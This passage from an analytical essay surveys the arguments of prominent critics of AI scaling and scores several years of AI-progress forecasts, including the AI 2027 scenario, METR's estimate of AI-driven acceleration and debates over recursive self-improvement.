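In an experiment published in the late 1990s, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, the network copied every digit except the last, which it still output as 0. Each output digit had its own connections, and those for the last digit had been trained only to produce 0. A person would probably have inferred the rule "copy the number".

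Unlike that network, the transformers used in modern language models apply the same parameters at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying one token can carry over to the next. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments on composition, even plain networks learned to combine parts in new ways, which also suggests that neural networks can generalise what they learn.

"Interpolation" is also ambiguous. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun took it to mean that a new example lies inside the smallest convex shape that encloses the training examples. They showed that in data with hundreds of dimensions new examples almost never do, so by that definition networks extrapolate nearly all the time. Marcus's claim must therefore be about unfamiliar structure rather than geometry, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that unfamiliarity before a test.

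Mathematics now provides the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the interpolation premise. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is hard to describe as staying near known examples. However, the proof is written in Lean, which lets a conventional program check every step, and Marcus recommends using this sort of symbolic tool.

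Marcus has made a similar point about coding agents. In May, Marcus (2026) wrote that his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" had argued that purely scaling language models would not produce general intelligence and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. He said the essay had never been about revenue or AI's ultimate limits. Marcus regards Anthropic's Claude Code as a neurosymbolic hybrid because it relies on code interpreters and a surrounding program written in ordinary code. In an interview that year, summarised in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said that AI companies were quietly adopting symbolic methods while publicly maintaining that scaling would be enough.

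Whether this vindicates the argument depends on what the tools do. An interpreter carries out the long procedures that models failed at in Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment, much as a calculator does long arithmetic for a person. But the network still writes the program, a skill it learned through ordinary training. Marcus originally argued that networks could not form the general rule at all. A model that writes a correct program for any number of disks has, in some sense, stated that rule, although it may have memorised a textbook solution.

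Sutton and LeCun both reject neurosymbolic methods. Sutton told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", according to an article in Scientific American. The same article reports that LeCun, then at Meta, considered these methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reply that the approach covers many designs and is the most promising route to robust reasoning. Sutton's objection applies better to hand-written knowledge than to a general-purpose interpreter or proof checker, which contains no theory of any particular subject and becomes more useful as compute grows.

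Marcus's position on scaling has hardly changed. In February 2025, Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce general intelligence despite investment of about half a trillion dollars. That was true, but scaling may still succeed later. Marcus's undated essay *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* adds world models and causality to the list of missing parts, which brings Marcus closer to LeCun. Marcus has since shifted emphasis to money. In November, Marcus (2026) conceded in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that reliability may be improving, but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the investment. This is a separate claim, because a model could be a poor investment and still become generally intelligent.

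### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues that a test score can't measure intelligence by itself, because a developer can buy almost any skill with enough prior knowledge or practice. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already has into skill at something new. Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* expresses this as a formula, which in simplified form is

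intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + practice)]

Suppose two systems start with equal knowledge and reach the same level at a new game. If one needed a hundredth of the combined knowledge and practice that the other did, it is a hundred times more intelligent at that task by the formula. Scaling pre-training adds stored skills and the knowledge behind them, so it raises scores without necessarily raising the ratio. Chollet concludes that larger models may keep getting better at tests while making little progress towards general intelligence.

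However, in their 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues reported that scale improves efficiency too, because larger models learn more from each token. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 620 billion tokens of text to reach a loss of 2.1, while one with 70 billion parameters needs about 95 billion, less than a sixth as many.

But the same formula implies that even an infinitely large model would need about 37 billion tokens to reach that loss. A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, which is hundreds of times fewer. The comparison is loose, because children don't train to predict web pages and would do it poorly. Adding parameters narrows the gap but can't close it without a change in the training method.

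Gwern and others argue more boldly that pre-training produces a fast learner. OpenAI found in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 that larger models gained more from a few examples placed in the prompt. On this view, pre-training resembles evolution, a slow process that creates a mind able to learn quickly. If the trillions of tokens used in pre-training count as prior knowledge, the denominator of Chollet's formula is huge and the model scores badly. It scores much better if they are treated as the equivalent of evolution, which nobody counts against a human infant. Chollet responds by comparing systems only on tasks that need little prior knowledge, such as recognising objects and counting. That makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out most of the work for which people want general intelligence, where a large store of knowledge is an advantage.

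Chollet's view has shifted as models have improved. In an August 2024 talk, described in the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet said language models could not scale to general intelligence and attributed their apparent progress in weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes. After reasoning models solved the first ARC puzzles, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Chollet as accepting that a system that passes shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", but adding that passing gives little indication of how close the system is to human intelligence.

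Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a talk, reports that Chollet credits this advance to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a new problem while working on it, rather than to pre-training. The abstract of Chollet (2025), *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, begins by stating that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* also reports the view that the field's focus on ever larger models had blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence.

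By March 2026, when Chollet appeared on Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), the criticism had come to include the argument that scaling language models might be an inefficient route to general intelligence. Chollet's company, Ndea, was working on program synthesis, which searches for a short program that explains the examples instead of adjusting billions of parameters. Summify's notes on the episode include a guess that general intelligence might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, along with a large knowledge base. Chollet also attributed the success of coding agents to clear feedback, such as whether a program passes its tests. No program-synthesis system has yet matched language models across a wide range of work, so the claim that the approach is more efficient remains unproven.

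### LeCun: predicting text does not teach a model about the world

LeCun argues that most of what people know about objects, space and movement comes from sight, and that very little of it appears in writing. Public text on the internet amounts to about 10^14 bytes, roughly what reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. At 11 waking hours a day, the child receives about 1.7 megabytes a second. LeCun adds that the usual training method for text does not transfer directly to video. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no model can list every possible next frame of a film. A model that tries to predict every pixel wastes computation on details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

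LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the present scene x and the later scene y into short lists of numbers, s(x) and s(y). A predictor then tries to get from one to the other, given an action a:

training error = distance between predictor(s(x), a) and s(y)

The encoder can drop the leaves and keep the position of the car. It could also give every scene the same description, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so developers add safeguards. The system plans by running possible sequences of actions through the predictor and picking the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun concludes that general intelligence needs such a world model and that a language model, however large, will not acquire one.

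One reply is Gwern's argument that people write about the world they live in, so a model that predicts their words well has to represent part of that world. Kenneth Li and colleagues found direct evidence in 2022 when they trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was never shown a board, but it formed an internal record of which squares each player held. When the researchers altered this record, the model's next moves changed to match. Othello is a favourable case, however, because the moves determine the whole state of the board, whereas a written account of someone pouring tea omits nearly everything about how the liquid moves.

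The comparison of bytes is weaker than it looks, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a sentence conveys a lot of information in a few bytes. People who are blind from birth receive far less sensory data and are no less intelligent. LeCun has replied that this kind of learning needs redundancy, since a model can predict only what is partly repeated. That is a fair answer, but it means that the raw number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

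Many current models also train on images, audio and video, so the contrast between text and sensory data no longer applies to the whole field. LeCun's objection to predicting every detail would still apply to video generators, which generate plausible details where they can't predict the real ones.

Evidence for the alternative is promising but limited. LeCun said at the RAISE conference in July 2026 that V-JEPA models at AMI Labs, the AI company he founded after leaving Meta, can flag physically impossible events in a video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video and, with about 62 additional hours of robot recordings, could plan simple movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories. It improved with more video and larger encoders, so LeCun's approach also depends on scale. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's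 circle in May supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models remain brittle.

In Seoul in October, LeCun accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is far harder to predict, according to a Korea Herald report relayed in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). As evidence, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the teenager has already had some 16 years of practice at seeing and moving, but LeCun thinks language models lack that same experience.

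LeCun's overall judgement has not softened. In April, Brown University (2026) quoted him on the hundreds of billions invested in the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence: "It's complete BS." According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he still considered them a dead end in July. This judgement is compatible with his concession about mathematics and programming if human-level intelligence includes physical skill. If it means only intellectual work, the concession greatly weakens his argument, and it is unclear how much of the remaining work depends on an intuitive understanding of the physical world.

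### Sutton: a general intelligence has to keep learning

Sutton defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals. An intelligent system acts, observes what happens and changes its behaviour to do better. A pre-trained language model learns to predict what a person would say next, but gets no feedback from the world on whether saying it was a good idea. Once a company releases the model, its parameters usually stay fixed. No training set can cover everything that a system will meet, so Sutton argues that a general intelligence must learn continually from its own experience. He and the DeepMind researcher David Silver made this case in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

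After interviewing Sutton, Patel objected that imitation and experience are compatible. A model can start by imitating humans and then improve by trial and error, as the original AlphaGo did before it beat the best human players. Reasoning models already do this, starting with human text. This training answers the complaint that language models have no goals and get no feedback, at least for problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends on whether the answer is correct rather than on a person's opinion.

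Scaling does not address the complaint that models stop learning once they are released. Developers work around this by letting a model read notes from earlier sessions and by training new versions every few months. An agent with good notes can pick up a company's procedures without changing its parameters. It is less clear whether notes can replace years of practice, since skills like a surgeon's are hard to write down.

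Changing the parameters continually raises two technical problems. One is forgetting, which can already follow ordinary fine-tuning. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Researchers had seen plasticity loss mostly in small networks and artificial tasks until June 2026, when Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for it in language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters. (These counts leave out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token.)

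The models trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then started again. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how fast its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. More training on the other languages at first helped most models learn Vietnamese, but later began to hurt. The two smallest models got worse after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh.

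The turning point followed a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to deteriorate, and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters multiplies T by about 1.8. The table applies the formula to several model sizes, but only the first two rows are within the range tested.

| Parameters | Tokens before plasticity declines | Tokens per parameter |
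|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 22 billion | 4,500 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 70 billion | 60 trillion | 860 |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion | 540 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays plasticity loss, with diminishing returns, but can't prevent it. They note that their estimate for 1-billion-parameter models agrees with earlier work by Jacob Springer and colleagues. That work found that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after training on more than 2 trillion tokens, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent harm at 2 trillion.

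Models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages together instead of switching abruptly between them, though the largest did so more slowly. Looking inside the networks for an explanation, the researchers found that more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer of one model had become nearly inactive. However, neither this nor any other sign tracked the decline in every model.

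The conclusion is sound for a system that trains for ever, but the same formula gives less cause for concern about ordinary pre-training. It implies that a model with a trillion parameters would use up all 300 trillion tokens of public human text before its plasticity declined. The effect is also small so far. At its best point, the largest model was still more than 1.5 per cent better than at the start, and the researchers had to smooth their data to find where each decline began. The estimate also depends on a very long extrapolation, from 314 million parameters to a trillion.

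Plasticity loss may be fixable without a new theory of intelligence. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest limiting the growth of parameters more strongly, or periodically resetting units that have become inactive. If either remedy works at large scale, plasticity loss will turn out to be a fault in the training method. Sutton's broader claim would still stand, because a network that can keep learning still needs something useful to learn from.

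### Sutskever and Hooker: new ideas now matter more

Sutskever, once among the firmest believers in scale, told a conference in 2014 that a big enough network with enough data was guaranteed to succeed. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he divided the field's history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research. He argued that pre-training gave companies a dependable recipe, but that data are finite and budgets are already enormous, so another hundredfold increase would improve models without transforming what they can do. He also said that models generalise far worse than people, comparing them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has less general ability than one who does well after 100 hours.

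Sutskever later clarified that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. The fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss in 2026 is therefore consistent with the argument, as is the evidence that better data and methods caused much of that fall.

In the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argues that the link between compute and performance has become unreliable, because small recent models regularly beat much larger old ones. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, released the year before. Hooker concludes that researchers will gain more from better data, new architectures and more adaptable systems than from size.

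The Falcon comparison is weaker evidence against scaling than it seems. Llama 3, the smaller model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, over four times Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula it still took only about a fifth of the compute, which shows that methods and data quality improved. But a scaling law describes models trained with the same methods and quality of data. Improving these lowers the loss at every scale, and a larger model trained the new way still beats a smaller one.

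The value of new ideas may also depend largely on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the algorithmic improvements they tested saved little compute in small experiments. The largest gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grew with compute. A laboratory without large computers might have judged the transformer a modest advance. This supports Sutskever's description of the new period as research with big computers more than it supports a general move away from scale.

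The critics' claim about generalisation remains. The Chinchilla calculation supports the view that adding parameters alone won't let models learn from as little data as people do. Kim and Kotha's experiments, in which better training methods cut the text required to about a fifth, suggest that some of this gap comes from methods chosen when text was plentiful. Nobody knows how much further better methods can reduce the data needed, and Sutskever has not published the method that is supposed to close the gap.

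### Is the objection really to scale?

Most of these critics object to what developers are scaling. The table lists the change each critic wants and the role scale would still play.

| Critic | Main change wanted | Role left for scale |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Architecture: explicit symbols and rules | Useful for the neural part |
| Chollet | Learning method: adaptation to each new task | Supplies knowledge, at a high price |
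| LeCun | Objective, data and architecture: abstract prediction from the senses | Large, once the objective is right |
| Sutton | Objective and training process: rewards from continual experience | Large |
| Sutskever | Learning method: better generalisation | Continues to help |
| Hooker | Research priorities: data, design and adaptability | Shrinking |

Only Hooker's argument and the part of Sutskever's about finite data depend on diminishing returns. LeCun and Sutton could be right even if the scaling curve never flattened, because they think it measures progress at the wrong task. Conversely, steeply diminishing returns would not show that a network needs symbols.

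Scaling can also change the objective without anybody intending it. Companies added images and video to get more training data, and turned to reinforcement learning to get more gains from compute. Each step moved their models somewhat closer to what LeCun and Sutton recommend, so a future system might satisfy a critic even if its developers see it as the next stage of scaling.

### What researchers told the AAAI

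The most cited evidence of expert opinion is a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76 per cent of the 475 respondents said this about scaling up large language models. The survey question was broader, since "current AI approaches" could include reinforcement learning, robotics and search. It was also vaguer, because a respondent who thought language models needed better memory might have counted that as a new approach or as ordinary engineering.

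Far fewer than 475 people may have answered the questions on general intelligence, because respondents could choose their topics. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share for general intelligence was similar, between about 150 and 260 people answered. The sample was also not random. Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Academics may judge the matter more independently than company staff, but they also have less access to the largest models.

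Other answers suggest sympathy with particular critics. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8 per cent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. This is close to Marcus's position, although it is hard to say what "half" would mean in a system like Claude Code. Of those who chose the questions on embodied AI, 75 per cent agreed that embodiment was important for the field's future, as LeCun might expect, but people who choose that topic are likely to care about it already.

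The report appeared in March 2025, so the respondents, who were mostly academics, had seen only the first reasoning models and none of the mathematical proofs of 2026. They also could not indicate whether they doubted the scale, the training objective or the architecture, so Sutton and Marcus could have given the same answer for different reasons.

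## How have forecasts of a plateau and of continued progress fared?

The AAAI's respondents gave no date by which they expected current approaches to fall short, so no event can prove them right or wrong. Others on both sides have made predictions with dates. Many of these combine several claims, so a forecaster can be right that models will stay unreliable but wrong that they will stop improving.

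### Marcus's wall

In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the magazine Nautilus published Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and pointed to signs that scaling was faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. This was wrong as a forecast about deep learning in general, since GPT-4 came out a year later and reasoned far better than earlier models. The warning about truthfulness has proved more accurate, because models still generate confidently worded falsehoods.

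Marcus's later predictions were easier to check. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring a price war between makers of similar models, but no massive advance and no robust solution to hallucinations. Prices fell and the hallucinations continued, but that December OpenAI's o3 scored much higher than earlier models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On 1 January 2025 he predicted that agents would be "far from reliable" that year except perhaps in narrow uses, and the Princeton group's measurements support that.

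Forecasters were most clearly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in the subject. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

One of Marcus's bets is still open. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would complete at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from mastering a new video game within hours to writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

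### Slowdown or surge in 2025?

The November 2024 reports that larger training runs were disappointing were reasonably accurate about pre-training until early 2026, when OpenAI's training loss began to fall much faster. Anyone who took them as a forecast for AI as a whole was wrong much sooner, because reasoning models were already improving quickly.

People who expected a surge in 2025 were wrong too. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for a 50 per cent time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

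*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), was the most detailed forecast of fast progress. They described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, which they considered the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to 75 per cent in July. The scenario had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

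The scenario, written by some of the firmest believers in rapid progress, also predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in theory but "in practice unreliable". Marcus, the best-known critic of scaling, had predicted much the same, and this came true.

### What laboratory leaders promised

The website AI Forecast Ledger tracks eleven prominent predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By early September 2026 it had settled five. It marked as correct the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and marked the other four, shown in the table, as missed.

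| Forecaster | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", as AI would be better within five years |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | The first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months |

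The site picks the loudest predictions and has settled few of them, so one success in five is not a meaningful hit rate. Its verdicts also don't show how far off a forecast was. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code merged at the company. A later securities filing put the share for September above 90 per cent. Anthropic itself therefore reached the level Amodei had predicted about a year late, and his prediction was not limited to one company.

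An earlier forecast by Amodei did better. In a 2023 interview, quoted in a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, he said that within two or three years an hour's conversation with a model could be like talking to "a generally well educated human". That has probably come true, though nobody agreed on a test beforehand. The most important forecasts are still unresolved. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted general intelligence within five years.

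### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

On 24 October 2026 Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of general intelligence by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well.

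The table includes some of Todd's forecasts, made in or after August 2025 for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
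| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

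Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 97 per cent in 2030, and models nearly reached that level more than three years early.

The largest error is about mathematics. The 2054 estimate comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It concerned problems like the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. In November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Ten months later, an OpenAI model solved the one on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

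Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can multiply. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year. Adding two points a year gives 10 per cent three years later, while doubling the score each year gives 32 per cent.

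The forecasts erred in both directions. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

The review is a limited scorecard because Todd chose which forecasts to include and partly graded their own work. The forecasts also cover the same short period, so their errors are not independent. A single speed-up in progress would lead everyone who extrapolated the old trend to underestimate progress on many measures at once.

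### Forecasters who came closer

Some people anticipated the benchmark scores of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates the forecasts of 421 survey respondents. Most were early in their careers, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
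|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey respondents' FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, although o3's score of 24 per cent, announced soon after the survey opened, helped those who answered later. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and underestimated revenue by nearly half. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 per cent did.

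Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. A person can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect general intelligence to take decades, if they think benchmarks measure little of what real work requires. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for general intelligence is right.

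Expertise has not been a reliable guide either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The tournament began in 2022 with 169 participants, and the 38 questions included climate, nuclear and biological risks as well as AI. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

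### The revisions of November 2026

In early November 2026 METR published an estimate, based on three months inside Anthropic, that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Several forecasters changed the dates in their forecasts within days.

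The largest change came from the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Treating 80 per cent as a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives roughly the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Under their most optimistic model, published in August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

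The forecasters predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given even odds of it happening before 2029. All of them now think it will likely happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

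Several simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date fell to February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on recent Anthropic data. The conclusion also depends on which value in METR's range is used. If Anthropic's overall speed-up were only 1.3-fold, the same arithmetic would attribute a factor of about 1.2 to AI, which would be far less surprising. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

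The group's dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep, was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and had moved to mid-2028 by April (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the forecasts became only slightly shorter in August. It is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but a date that moves this much in a year should have a wide margin of error.

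Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Three days after the November update, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

METR's estimate was one reason, and progress in mathematics was another. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks models will make similar progress in AI research, because both fields reward persistence and the ability to connect existing ideas, and both let a model check its results. Toby Ord has objected that models show little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies need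 these abilities less than mathematicians do, since a company mainly wants to know whether a training recipe works.

Epoch AI's October test is evidence against the comparison, since models fell far short when they had to invent a training method themselves.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, gave a later median of 2040 for full automation in a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil had also shortened that estimate. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil said that general intelligence would take another three decades.

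Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts it at over 50 per cent. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does the research, limitations such as the need for enormous amounts of data will quickly disappear.

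Their predictions for 2027 offer an early test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold in the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Do returns to AI research diminish too?

Even if AI systems do all the research, each discovery may be harder to make than the last. Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that this will prevent a runaway acceleration. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

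A simplified calculation shows what such a gap would mean. Suppose an improvement of one unit makes AI better at research, and the better AI then finds g units of further improvement. Those lead to another g² units, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

If the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength needed for unlimited growth, g is between 0.1 and 0.2. The total is then 1.11 to 1.25 units, so AI's help adds 11 to 25 per cent to the original improvement before fading out. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Naam's full model is more detailed, but the dispute is about whether g is below 1 for AI research.

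Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

One part of the case has weakened since September. Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and METR has since reported that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. But a doubling does not amount to runaway acceleration, and Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing rapidly. Settling the matter would require data on how much extra progress each further improvement in AI produces when compute is held fixed.

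Other critics worry that AI systems are too narrow to improve themselves in general. Patel accepts that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit Patel's videos, but points out that it is still better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Patel expects automated research to produce a comparable gain in a single year. Another objection is that choosing a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel answers that researchers already have several, including loss on unseen text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar game.

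These replies make a reasonable case that AI can do much of the research, but they do not address Naam's argument, which is about how much each round of research yields even if it is fully automated. Patel's estimate of a year's progress depends on that yield staying high.

The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on this question. In an introduction to Naam's essay, he had pointed out that AI is already superhuman in many respects and may soon be in most, with or without an explosion.

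### What a good or bad forecast can show

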